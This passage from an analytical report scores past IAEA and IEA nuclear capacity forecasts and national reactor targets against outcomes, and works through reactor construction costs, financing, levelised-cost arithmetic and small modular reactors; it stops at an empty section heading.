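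The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 forecast of 40 GW for 1980 was the most accurate long-range forecast in the first table. Made 18 years ahead, it was only about a quarter too low. The commission made it before the rush of orders in the mid-1960s. Its later forecasts were less accurate, although they covered shorter periods and the commission had more reactors to base them on.

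## Forecasts made since the mid-1980s, against outcomes

The IAEA has published a low and a high projection of nuclear capacity every year since 1981, in much the same form, which makes its series the best long test of nuclear forecasting. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) compares the agency's projections from the 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005 editions with actual world capacity. The next table shows one target year from each of those editions and from the 2010 and 2016 editions. Capacity is in net gigawatts, and a plus sign means the projection was too high.

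| Edition | Capacity at the time | Target year | Low | High | Outcome | Error, low | Error, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 247 | 2000 | 502 | 702 | 350 | +43% | +101% |
| 1990 | 319 | 2005 | 450 | 528 | 368 | +22% | +43% |
| 1995 | 343 | 2010 | 391 | 476 | 375 | +4% | +27% |
| 2000 | 350 | 2020 | 300 | 520 | 393 | −24% | +32% |
| 2005 | 368 | 2020 | 416 | 516 | 393 | +6% | +31% |
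| 2010 | 372 | 2020 | 453 | 550 | 393 | +15% | +40% |
| 2016 | 383 | 2020 | 377 | 431 | 393 | −4% | +10% |

These editions and those of 2006 and 2015 allow 19 comparisons between a projected range and an outcome. Capacity was below the low case in 13, inside the range in six and above the high case in none. Assuming no change in capacity would have been more accurate than the low case in five of the seven rows, and more accurate than the high case in all seven.

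These errors look smaller than they are because the totals include reactors that were already running, which nobody had to predict. The high case did much worse on growth alone. In each of the seven rows, actual growth in world capacity was only 12% to 25% of the growth projected in the high case.

In 2007 the agency concluded that its projections were improving. Actual capacity had been 70% of the low case in its 15-year projection from 1985, and 82% in the one from 1990, which it took as a sign that plans were becoming more realistic. Much of the improvement came from projecting less growth. The 1985 low case had capacity doubling in 15 years, while the 1995 low case had it growing by 14%. When the agency projected faster growth again, its errors grew. The 2010 edition had a larger error for 2020 than the 2005 edition, even though 2020 was only ten years away.

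### The decline that forecasters expected around 2000

By 2000 the agency's low case projected that capacity would fall by 50 GW over 20 years, but it rose by 43 GW. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of 2000 was also too low. Its single scenario projected 323 GW in 2020, which the World Nuclear Association notes was 22% below the actual 415 GW (both figures are gross).

The US government's *International Energy Outlook* also forecast decline for a time. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, the 2005 edition explained that earlier editions had done so because they assumed companies would build few reactors and close old ones at the end of their operating lives. The magazine noted that people who knew the industry had for years expected most American owners to apply for longer licences.

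Operators also learned to run their reactors for more of the year. The world average capacity factor rose from 67.7% in 1990 to 81.4% in 2005. The IAEA calculates that this added as much electricity as building about 74 reactors of 1 GW each. This is why fission's share of electricity stayed at 16% to 17% from 1986 to 2005, even though far fewer reactors started up than forecasters expected in 1985. Operators can't repeat an improvement of that size, because the average is now close to 84%.

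The industry's own forecast was the most accurate. In 2000 the Uranium Institute, now the World Nuclear Association, projected 395 GW of nuclear capacity for 2020. The association puts the actual figure at 398 GW, so the forecast was off by less than 1%. The association chose this example itself, and its 398 GW includes idle Japanese reactors. Leaving out about 20 GW of them would raise the error to about 5%, still far smaller than the IEA's.

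### The nuclear renaissance and Fukushima

From about 2005, politicians and the industry began to talk of a "nuclear renaissance". The IAEA raised its projections for 2030 as optimism grew, then lowered them for most of the following decade.

| Edition | Low case for 2030, GW | High case for 2030, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 418 | 640 |
| 2006 | 414 | 679 |
| 2008 | 473 | 748 |
| 2009 | about 510 | about 810 |
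| 2010 | 546 | 803 |
| 2011 | 501 | 746 |
| 2012 | 456 | 740 |
| 2013 | 435 | 722 |
| 2015 | 385 | 632 |
| 2016 | 390 | 598 |
| 2019 | about 370 | about 500 |
| 2025 | 425 | 445 |

Between the 2005 and 2010 editions, the IAEA raised its low case by 31% and its high case by 25%, while actual capacity rose by 2%, from 368 to 375 GW. The agency gave sensible reasons for its optimism, including better-run reactors, worries about energy security, and expansion plans in China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. But *Nuclear's Great Expectations*, which announced the 2008 increase, also reported that fission's share of electricity had just dropped by another percentage point, to 14%.

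The IAEA raised both projections again in 2009, by 8%, despite the financial crisis. In its 2010 edition, it argued that the crisis might delay some projects, but that population growth, climate policy and demand for electricity still pointed to strong growth in nuclear power.

In 2011, after the March accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the IAEA said the accident would slow the growth of nuclear power but not reverse it, and cut its low case for 2030 by 8% and its high case by 7%. In 2012 it cut the low case again, to roughly the capacity it had previously expected in 2020. World Nuclear News' *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity* (2013) and Enerdata's *IAEA expects global nuclear capacity to reach 385 to 632 GW* describe further reductions. By 2019 the agency expected capacity in 2030 to be between 8% lower and 25% higher than it was then, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA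 report says global power demand requires large increase in nuclear*.

The agency spread its response to the accident over eight years. If forecasters fully account for news when it arrives, their next revision is as likely to be up as down. But the high case fell in every edition in the table from 2010 to 2019. The experts seem to have adjusted too little each time, perhaps because they judge projects one at a time and a delayed project stays on the list until someone cancels it.

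Even the first warning was too optimistic about nuclear growth. World reactor capacity was 375 GW at the end of 2010 and 377 GW at the end of 2025. The later figure excludes suspended reactors, but including them gives growth of only about 6% in 15 years.

### How much of the shortfall Fukushima explains

The regional figures suggest that one unforeseeable accident does not alone explain the errors in the 2010 forecasts. The next table compares the 2010 low case with the capacity the IAEA recorded at the end of 2020.

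| Region | End of 2009, GW | Low case for 2020, GW | Actual 2020, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far East | 78 | 148 | 106 |
| North America | 113 | 122 | 110 |
| Western Europe | 123 | 93 | 105 |
| Eastern Europe | 48 | 67 | 55 |
| Rest of the world | 10 | 23 | 17 |
| World | 372 | 453 | 393 |

Germany closed eight reactors soon after the accident, but Western Europe still exceeded the low case because the experts had already assumed many closures there. The Far East accounts for 42 GW of the shortfall. Japan's permanent closures removed about 15 GW of capacity, and much of the remaining gap comes from new reactors that the region didn't finish in time. North America and Eastern Europe were each 12 GW short.

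Fukushima had a larger effect on generation, since most of Japan's remaining reactors were still idle in 2020. Between 2009 and 2020, Japanese nuclear output fell from 263 to 43 TWh and German output from 128 to 61 TWh. Together these losses come to 287 TWh, so the accident directly accounts for less than 40% of the 761 TWh by which world generation fell short of the low case. It also had indirect effects, such as a pause in Chinese approvals and stricter safety requirements elsewhere. In its 2016 edition, the IAEA also blamed cheap natural gas, subsidised renewables, weak finance and longer construction times.

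### Forecasts of the share

The agency also projected total electricity generation, so its forecasts of fission's share can be compared directly with outcomes. For 2020, its share forecasts were less accurate than its capacity forecasts.

| Edition | Nuclear generation, TWh | All generation, TWh | Fission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3,102–3,803 | 21,242–27,133 | 14.0–14.6% |
| 2010 | 3,314–4,006 | 22,735–24,965 | 14.6–16.0% |
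| 2016 | 2,758–3,103 | 24,798–26,386 | 11.1–11.8% |
| Actual 2020 | 2,553 | 25,124 | 10.2% |

The agency forecast electricity demand well. Total generation fell inside the range in two editions and was less than 1% above it in the third. Fission's output was below every range, even the one published four years before. The pandemic cut nuclear output by 4% and total generation by 2% in 2020, but fission's share had been only 10.4% in 2019, so the forecasts would have been too high even without the pandemic.

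Forecasters in 1980 overestimated both demand and nuclear capacity, so their error in nuclear's share was smaller than their error in capacity. The forecasts of 2006 and 2010 were roughly right about demand, so their error in the share was about as large as their error in capacity.

The 2016 edition got capacity right and the share wrong because the agency counted idle reactors in full towards capacity, although they add nothing to the share. The agency's figure of 393 GW for 2020 included idle Japanese reactors, as did its projections. It has since reclassified most of these as suspended. Without about 20 GW of them, the 2020 figure would be near 373 GW, just below the 2016 low case.

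### The rising projections for 2050

In 2020 the IAEA projected 715 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050 in its high case and 363 GW in its low case, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*. The high case has since risen to 792, 873, 890, 950, 992 and, in the 2026 edition, 1,045 GW. The 2021 increase was the first since Fukushima, according to World Nuclear News' *Doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 requires 'concerted action', says IAEA*. The low case has risen by a larger percentage, to 641 GW, which is close to the high case of 2020.

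Over the same period, operating capacity went from 393 to 377 GW, or to about 397 GW if suspended reactors are still counted. The agency attributed the 2021 increase in its projections to growing recognition of climate change and of nuclear power's part in reducing emissions. In 2025 one of its energy planners, Jessica Callen-Kovtunova, cited a better climate for investment, demand from technology companies and new interest from development banks, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. Capacity under construction is firmer evidence than these reasons to expect orders. It grew by 18%, from 54 GW at the end of 2020 to 64 GW at the end of 2024, the figure in Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025). The high case rose by 39% between the 2020 and 2025 editions.

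The projected shares for 2050 have followed a different path from the gigawatts.

| Edition | Capacity in 2050, GW | All generation in 2050, TWh | Fission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 590–1,415 | 61,503 | 7.1–17.0% |
| 2016 | 417–898 | 72,037 | 4.7–10.0% |
| 2021 | 392–792 | about 50,000 | about 6–12% |
| 2025 | 561–992 | 62,944 | 7.2–12.5% |

Between 2016 and 2021 the agency lowered its capacity forecasts but raised fission's projected share, because it had cut its estimate of total generation by nearly a third. These demand estimates have varied about as much as the high case for reactors, so the accuracy of the demand forecasts for 2020 gives little reason to expect the same for 2050.

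Even after six increases, the high case for 2050 is 26% below the one projected in 2010, while the low case is 9% above its 2010 counterpart. The agency has become more confident that nuclear capacity will grow, but it no longer considers growth on the scale of its 2010 high case plausible.

### The IEA's revisions

The IEA raised its forecasts later and more quickly. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that the 2024 outlook forecast only modest nuclear growth and had just one small paragraph specifically about nuclear power in its 396 pages. In the Stated Policies scenario, nuclear capacity in 2050 was 647 GW in that edition, 784 GW in the 2025 edition and 886 GW in the 2026 edition, an increase of 37% in two years.

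Press reports make this series hard to follow. World Nuclear News' *IEA forecasts continued nuclear capacity growth to 2050* gave the Stated Policies figure of 647 GW. A year later, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA* gave 728 GW for "a scenario based on existing energy policies", which is the Current Policies figure. Comparing the two articles gives an increase of 81 GW, but the Stated Policies figure rose by 137 GW. The Current Policies figure rose by 97 GW in the next edition, to 825 GW.

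The Net Zero scenario's figure for nuclear capacity has also risen, from 812 GW in 2021 to 916, 1,017, 1,079 and 1,203 GW in successive revisions. The World Nuclear Association explains that a scenario with a fixed goal has to become more ambitious whenever the world falls behind. The higher figures can therefore result from slow progress toward the goal, so they are not evidence that nuclear power's prospects have improved.

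The agency's forecasts are more reliable over short periods. It correctly expected nuclear output to set a record in 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*). This was not a demanding test, since output rose only about 1% from the previous year.

### National targets

Forecasts rest on national plans, and the plans have their own record.

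| Country | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | 40 GW by 2020 (plan of 2007) | 47.5 GW |
| China | 58 GW by 2020 (plan of 2012) | 47.5 GW |
| India | 20 GW by 2020 | 6.3 GW |
| United States | 28 reactors in licence applications, 2007–2009 | 2 built |
| France | Cut fission to 50% of electricity by 2025 (law of 2015) | About two-thirds in 2024 |
| Sweden | Close all reactors by 2010 (decision of 1980) | 30% of electricity in 2020 |

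China beat its first target and reached 82% of its second, which it set after Fukushima and after scaling back more ambitious ideas. It also planned to have 30 GW under construction in 2020 but had less than 13 GW. India reached less than a third of its goal.

In the United States, companies applied for licences to build and run 28 reactors but began building only four. They finished two, at Vogtle in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024, and abandoned the other two, in South Carolina, in 2017. The applications were a much weaker commitment than they appeared at the time, because a company could receive a licence and still decide not to build.

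The table includes the French and Swedish cases because governments also miss targets for closing reactors. Closing a working plant requires replacement electricity, and a later government may prefer to keep the plant running. Germany did complete its phase-out, in 2023. Forecasters who discount plans to build reactors should also discount some plans to close them, which forecasters around 2000 failed to do.

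### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The agencies respond to this scoring by saying that they publish projections and scenarios, not forecasts. On this view, a projection fails only if its conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions.

This is a good defence of the Net Zero scenario, and a partial one of Stated Policies, since governments can change their policies after the IEA has described them. It works less well for the IAEA's two cases, because the agency calls its range plausible and its low case conservative. That low case was too high in 13 of 19 comparisons, which is evidence about the experts' judgement. The agency itself treated its projections as testable when it calculated how much of each had come true.

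The 2006 high case assumed "essentially full implementation" of the long-term plans that governments and utilities had announced, so its errors measure how far countries fell short of their own plans. Those errors are useful for judging the latest World Nuclear Association total for 2050, 1,467 GW, which also assumes that countries meet their goals.

### Turning past errors into ranges

A forecaster can use past errors to estimate how wrong a new projection might be. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) did this for the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US government's domestic energy projections, which had sometimes differed from outcomes by several hundred percent. For each quantity, such as coal production or the price of gas, they grouped the errors in past editions by how many years ahead the projections were made. They then put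 a distribution of those errors around the latest projection, which gave a range with probabilities instead of a single line.

To test the method, Kaack and colleagues built ranges from the errors known at an earlier date and checked them against later outcomes. They scored each forecast by how much of its probability lay near the outcome. A bell curve fitted to past errors did comparatively well, and better than the alternative scenarios that the outlook offered as a guide to uncertainty.

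Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) found in *What Can History Teach Us?* that most older forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were too high, and that the forecasters were too sure of them. The forecasters left out surprises that their models couldn't represent, above all how much more efficiently the country would use energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

The same exercise can be done crudely with the IAEA's record. For the 1985 to 2005 editions in the first table, the outcome 15 or 20 years later was between 58% and 96% of the midpoint of the forecast range, and 80% on average. The 2026 edition gives a range of 535 to 692 GW for 2040, with a midpoint of 614 GW. Applying those percentages to the midpoint gives 357 to 588 GW, and 491 GW on average. If reactors run as much as in 2025 and total electricity generation reaches 46,302 TWh, as in the IAEA's latest available projection, fission's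 share of electricity in 2040 would be between 5.5% and 9.1%, and 7.6% on average.

Discounting only the forecast growth gives a lower and narrower range. The high case adds 315 GW by 2040. If 12% to 25% of that growth occurred, as with past forecasts, capacity would be 415 to 456 GW and the share 6.4% to 7.1%. Both calculations give central estimates of capacity below the agency's low case.

### How far to trust the discount

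Kaack and colleagues had decades of yearly errors for many quantities, whereas the calculation for 2040 uses only five editions, two of which share the same outcome. The bottom of its wider range depends entirely on the 1985 edition, from the year before the Chernobyl accident. Leaving that edition out would raise the lowest share from 5.5% to 7.2%. The 19 comparisons also overlap, since six of them concern capacity in 2020. The record covers only about three separate episodes, too few to support a precise correction: the slump in construction after the 1980s, the renaissance that Fukushima interrupted, and the years of pessimism that followed.

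The episodes suggest that the mood at the time of a forecast affects its accuracy. The editions of 2000, 2015 and 2016 came out when the industry's prospects looked poor, and capacity in 2020 was within all three ranges. The editions of 1985, 2005, 2006 and 2010 came out in more hopeful times, and every outcome so far has been below their low cases. The 2026 edition also came out at a hopeful time.

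Unlike in those earlier periods, China now accounts for about half of the reactors under construction, and it has finished nearly all the reactors it has started. Many of the plans that failed after 1985 and 2005 belonged to Western utilities, which could cancel when demand slowed or costs rose. It therefore makes sense to discount Chinese reactors already under construction very little, those China has only proposed more, and the latest American and Indian targets most, because they are many times larger than anything either country has recently built.

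## Construction cost and the cost of capital

Rising costs were a large part of the reason American utilities cancelled reactors that forecasters had counted on, in the 1970s and 1980s and again after 2008. They could also keep much of the capacity in today's targets from being built. Reactors use little fuel for the electricity they produce, so the price of that electricity depends mainly on what the plant costs to build, how long construction takes and what return investors want. All three are much lower in China than in Europe and North America.

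### The levelised-cost formula

The full formula for levelised cost, the constant price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that just recovers a plant's costs, is:

levelised cost = sum over all years of [(construction + operation + fuel + decommissioning) ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ sum over all years of [electricity generated ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here t is the year and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return after inflation that lenders and owners require. Dividing by (1 + r)^t makes both money and electricity count for less the later they come. The World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* stresses that levelised cost includes the cost of financing, which the "overnight" construction cost leaves out.

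Construction is by far the largest part of a reactor's cost. Decommissioning adds little because it comes so late. If dismantling a $6,000-per-kW plant costs 15% of the original investment and happens after 60 years, it adds about $0.70 per MWh at a 3% cost of capital and $0.14 at 7%.

The construction term can be worked out separately. Take a plant with an overnight cost of $6,000 per kW that runs for 60 years at a 90% capacity factor. Each kilowatt produces 7.884 MWh a year (8.76 × 0.9). The yearly payment that pays back one dollar, with its return, over n years is:

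capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 7% cost of capital over 60 years, the capital recovery factor is 0.0712, so each kilowatt of capacity must earn investors about $427 a year, or $54 per MWh. That falls to $27 per MWh at 3% and rises to $76 at 10%.

These figures assume that the plant appears overnight. In reality investors put in money for years before the plant earns anything, and they want a return on it from the start. If spending is even over a construction period of T years, with each year's money going out at mid-year, the overnight cost has to be multiplied by:

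(1 ÷ T) × sum for k = 1 to T of (1 + r)^(T − k + ½)

At a 10% cost of capital, a dollar spent in the first year of a ten-year build costs $2.47, including financing, by the time the reactor starts. The table gives the capital part of the levelised cost in dollars per MWh.

| | 3% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost only | 27 | 54 | 76 |
| With interest, 5-year build | 30 | 64 | 98 |
| With interest, 10-year build | 32 | 77 | 128 |

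Electricity from the most expensive plant in the table costs over four times as much per MWh as electricity from the cheapest, although both plants have the same overnight cost. Taking ten years to build a plant instead of five adds only about $2 per MWh at a 3% cost of capital, but about $30 at 10%. These figures exclude the extra wages and equipment hire that usually come with a delay.

A high cost of capital also makes a long plant life worth little to an investor. The last 20 of the plant's 60 years account for 16% of its discounted output at a 3% discount rate, but only 5% at 7% and 2% at 10%. Long lives therefore matter more to fission's future share than to the decision to build. Running below full power also raises the cost of each unit of electricity, and at the 73% capacity factor in the IEA's 2025 Net Zero scenario, the $64 in the middle of the table rises to almost $80.

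### Who carries the risk

The cost of capital is the average of the returns that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each supplies. If lenders supply 60% of the money at 5% and shareholders supply 40% and want 12%, it is 7.8%. Jain Family Institute's *Financing the Energy Transition* (2024) found that each fall of 0.4 percentage points in the cost of capital cuts the total cost of nuclear power by roughly 4%. The worked example gives a similar result, since going from 7% to 6.6% takes about $4 off the five-year figure, on a total of perhaps $90 including fuel and operation.

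Private investors want a high return because they wait a long time and may lose a lot. A large reactor breaks even 20 to 30 years after the project starts, according to the IEA's *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*, which summarises the agency's January 2025 report on the industry. Commercial banks typically look about five years ahead. Development banks can't fill the gap alone, because one large nuclear project typically needs more money than the eight largest development banks together lend for energy in a year.

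Governments can lower the return investors require by lending money themselves, guaranteeing an electricity price or covering cost overruns. In *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, Nye attributes the cheap capital of China's state-owned developers to record-low government bond yields, tax rebates, a central fund for spent fuel and long-term contracts for their electricity.

Britain's financing arrangement for Sizewell C, two large reactors on the Suffolk coast, gives private investors a regulated return and leaves most of the risk with the public. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by members of parliament, calls it "a terrible deal for the UK taxpayer". The official estimate of construction cost is £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. At the top of that range, consumers' bills could rise by £9.8 billion before the plant opens and by another £12 billion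 afterwards, while private investors would contribute only £30 million more. Those investors expect a return of over 10% a year. The Chemical Engineer's *Financing deal could cost public £22bn if Sizewell C overruns, MPs warn* (2026) adds that the overrun would bring them £3.76 billion in extra profit.

Capital looks cheap partly because consumers and taxpayers carry risk without payment, and levelised cost leaves that risk out. This affects whether the reactors are good value, but for a forecast it matters more that a government willing to carry the risk can build reactors that no private company would. But it can build only a limited number this way. In Policy Brief's *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (2026), the energy policy professor Stephen Thomas notes that Britain's National Wealth Fund has committed up to £36.6 billion to Sizewell C, about twice what it can lend to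 all its other projects.

### Construction costs since the 1960s

Most technologies get cheaper as people make more of them. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative construction. Researchers disagree about whether the learning rate for reactors is even positive.

The case that nuclear construction has a negative learning rate, meaning that costs rise with experience, is based largely on France, where central decisions, standard designs, stable rules and short construction times should have made reactors cheaper. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) pieced together the costs from little-known public records and found that they rose anyway. Adjusted for inflation, reactors from after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per megawatt as those from 1974. Grubler concluded that forecasters shouldn't assume large learning effects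 for a technology this complex, and that its true cost may be unknowable in advance. If so, least-cost models have no reliable cost estimate for nuclear power.

Two years later, France's national auditors published official construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to show that earlier work had overestimated the rise. Costs still went up as France moved to larger reactors, but they fell within each group of the same size and type because builders got better at each design.

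Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, widened the evidence to 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose quickly in the United States, much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in some countries at some times. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group where two of the three authors worked, notes in a summary with the same title that the main earlier studies together covered less than a third of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010.

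Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the original study used overnight cost, which leaves out interest, and that its choice of data was selective, for instance in ignoring problems with the French figures. Other critics argued that the study's methods limited what it could show about future reactors.

The objection about interest is valid for forecasts of what owners will pay, because slow construction raises that amount even when the overnight cost stays the same. But overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders improve with practice, because interest rates rose in the 1970s and 1980s for reasons unrelated to reactors. Neither reply overturns the main result that cost trends differed greatly between countries.

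The United States has the worst record on construction costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the overnight costs of 107 American plants over five decades by component. Later plants of an existing design cost more than the first, MIT News reported, although these are the plants where learning should reduce costs most clearly. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, which have little to do with the reactor itself. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers' productivity was as low as a thirteenth of what the industry's estimates assumed.

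Eash-Gates and colleagues traced much of the gap between planned and actual construction costs to conditions on site. Even when two plants share a design, the ground, the workforce and the sequence of deliveries differ, and a small problem can leave thousands of people waiting. They suggested designs that use less concrete and steel, and more automated construction. Another remedy may be for utilities to manage their own projects, since older statistical studies of American plants found significant learning only where they did.

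China provides the best recent evidence that construction costs need not rise. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected plant-level costs from public sources for *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since.

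Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in China's construction costs mainly to replacing imports. Chinese companies began with simple parts and civil engineering, moved on to safety-critical components between 2005 and 2010, and can now make some items, such as cranes and pumps, for half the imported price. Plants with more domestic content cost less per kilowatt. Domestic content rose over the same years as experience and plant size, so this correlation doesn't prove that it lowered costs, but the researchers found that experience and size alone couldn't explain the fall. They also credit stable rules, guaranteed electricity prices and cheap state loans. They warn that exchange rates and inflation make direct comparisons between countries unreliable. The trend in China's costs is therefore firmer evidence than their level.

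The period of stable costs may be more useful to a forecaster than the halving that preceded it, which most commentary on this study stresses. China has started up 53 reactors since 2006, doubling its cumulative total about three times with no lasting fall in unit cost, so the learning rate over the largest building programme of the century was close to zero. Chinese builders did hold costs steady while wages rose and designs added safety features, which no Western country managed. But a forecast in which reactors keep getting cheaper requires a sustained fall in costs that China has not achieved in the past 20 years.

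### Recent projects

Western reactor projects since 2005 have run late and over budget. Rosatom Newsletter cites an IEA finding that large reactors in Europe and the United States entered service eight years late on average and cost 2.5 times the original estimate. The next table gives the best-known cases, with one project from the United Arab Emirates for comparison.

| Project | Capacity | Early estimate | Latest figure | Ratio | Latest figure per kW | Delay to first power |
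|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah 1–4, Emirates | 5.3 GW | $20bn | about $32bn | 1.6 | $6,000 | 3 years |
| Vogtle 3–4, United States | 2.2 GW | $14bn | $35bn | 2.5 | $16,000 | 7 years |
| Hinkley Point C, England | 3.2 GW | $19bn | $59bn | 3.1 | $18,000 | unfinished |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 1.6 GW | €3bn | about €11bn | 3.7 | €7,000 | 13 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | 1.6 GW | €3.3bn | €13.2bn | 4.0 | €8,000 | 12 years |

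The ratios are rough because the figures come from different years and only some include interest. For example, the €13.2 billion figure for Flamanville is in 2015 prices and excludes interest, but French auditors put the total at €23.7 billion, or nearly €15,000 per kW, in 2023 prices with financing included.

*How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* gives the Vogtle total, which includes financing, and reports that the two reactors took 11 years. If interest ran at about 7% over ten years, the overnight cost was around $11,000 per kW.

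The figures for Hinkley Point C come from *Cost creep or cost leap?* (Pentz Gunter, 2026), an extract from a book campaigning against nuclear power. Part of the increase is inflation. The schedule is easier to judge. In April 2007 the head of EDF's British business promised that the company would switch on its first new British plant before Christmas 2017 (Watts, 2026, *Hinkley Point C Is Late*), but builders did not pour the first concrete until that year.

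Barakah was late and over budget too, but by much less. Its Korean builder had been constructing reactors at home without a long break. At Barakah it used a design it already knew and built four reactors in a row. The IEA also finds that overruns have been smaller in South Korea and the Emirates, where builders repeated standard designs.

These differences have a large effect on the levelised cost of electricity. For a plant that costs $11,000 per kW and takes ten years to build, with a 7% cost of capital, the capital part of the levelised cost is about $142 per MWh. It is about $12 per MWh for a plant that costs $2,500 per kW, a typical estimate for China, and takes five years to build, with a 3% cost of capital.

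### What forecasters assume

Most official cost estimates have been well below what recent Western reactors have cost. In 2020 the IEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published a joint study of plants due to start by 2025. NucNet (2020) reports that its overnight costs for new reactors ranged from $2,157 to $6,920 per kW, depending on the country, and its levelised costs from about $55 to $95 per MWh. Keeping an existing reactor running cost less than $40 per MWh. *Nuclear electricity costs set to decrease, study finds* (World Nuclear News, 2020) reports that the study used the same discount rates as the worked example above: 3%, 7% and 10%. Vogtle, which was under construction at the time, ended up costing far more than the top of the study's range.

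In similar work from 2025, the IEA projects that large reactors will cost about $4,500 per kW in the United States and Europe and $2,500 in China by 2040, if builders keep to budget. With a cost of capital between 4% and 8%, electricity from a new large reactor would cost $50–70 per MWh in China, $60–100 in the United States and $75–110 in the European Union. The agency's 2026 scenarios use a higher cost of capital, 8–9%, but still rely on "nth-of-a-kind" construction costs.

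The cautious financing assumption therefore partly offsets the optimistic construction assumption. At $4,500 per kW, an 8% cost of capital and a five-year build, capital costs are about $56 per MWh. A Western builder with a real cost of $8,000 per kW would need a cost of capital under 5% to match that. Only a government can supply capital at that rate, so on these numbers the IEA's Western reactors require either a large fall in construction cost or a lot of public finance.

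Recent price trends don't help nuclear power. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the investment bank Lazard found levelised costs rising for every kind of power plant, and attributed the rise to more expensive capital, persistently high interest rates, tariffs and supply chain problems. These also affect new solar and wind plants, but builders finish those within a year or two, so less interest accumulates than on a nuclear plant.

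### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors (SMRs) lack the economies of scale of large reactors. By a common engineering rule, a plant's cost rises with its size to the power of about 0.6, so a 300 MW reactor would cost around 74% more per kilowatt than a 1,200 MW one of similar design. Developers hope to offset this by making most of the plant in factories, which would shorten construction and make costs fall faster with experience. At a 7% cost of capital, cutting the build from ten years to three would offset an overnight cost 29% higher. Lenders might also accept a lower return because each project would put less money at risk. The IEA expects small reactors to break even up to ten years sooner than large ones.

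So far, small reactors haven't saved construction time. New Nuclear Watch Institute (2026) notes that early ones took seven to nine years to build and that initial projects cost about twice as much per kilowatt as large reactors.

The IEA's 2025 figures give three outcomes for small reactors in 2050, which show how strongly a forecast can depend on the hoped-for savings. The last column converts capacity to a share of the 62,944 TWh in the IAEA's 2025 projection, assuming reactors run as much as they did in 2025.

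| Assumptions | Capacity in 2050 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Present policies, limited fall in cost | 40 GW | 0.5% |
| Strong policy support, under $5,000 per kW in the 2040s | 120 GW | 1.4% |
| The same support, with $4,500 per kW in the West and $2,500 in China by 2040 | 190 GW | 2.2% |

Small-reactor capacity in 2050 varies almost fivefold in the IEA's analysis, from 40 to 190 GW. The increase from 40 to 120 GW reflects both policy and cost, while the increase from 120 to 190 GW comes from cheaper construction alone. That second increase would add 0.8 percentage points to nuclear's share of world electricity if the small reactors don't replace large ones that owners would otherwise have built. The IAEA's supposedly conservative low case includes roughly 120 GW of small reactors in 2060, an amount that required strong policy support in the IEA's analysis for 2050.

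First plants cost around $10,000 per kW in the IEA's analysis for rich countries, so the cost has to halve. The learning rate this requires depends on how many designs are built. Building a thousand reactors of one design would take about ten doublings, and a learning rate of about 7% would be enough. If the thousand were split evenly among twenty designs, with no learning carried over between them, each design would go through fewer than six doublings and the rate would have to be about 12%. Companies are developing more than 80 designs.

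Ontario's first small reactor project, at Darlington, will cost C$20.9 billion for four 300 MW reactors, according to MIT Climate (2026). That averages about US$12,600 per kW. GE Hitachi, which designed the reactors, had advertised a target of $2,250 per kW for later units. Two other developers, Moltex and Westinghouse, had targets of $2,000 and $3,400 per kW.

Darlington's price is less surprising when compared with the IEA's starting cost of $10,000 per kW. Project budgets normally include interest, inflation and a reserve for problems, and without these Darlington's figure may be close to the IEA's. The IEA's starting cost therefore looks realistic, but the fall it projects is harder to defend. The agency expects the world to spend $670 billion on small reactors by 2050 to build 120 GW, an average of about $5,600 per kW. At Darlington's price, the same money would buy 53 GW.

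Even Darlington's budget assumes that later reactors will cost less than the first. Ontario put the first reactor at C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four will share. The rest of the budget averages C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than the first. That implies a learning rate of nearly 20%, meaning that costs fall by that much each time the number of reactors built doubles. Solar panels have achieved about the same rate, but no national reactor programme on record has come close.

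### Whether Western costs will fall

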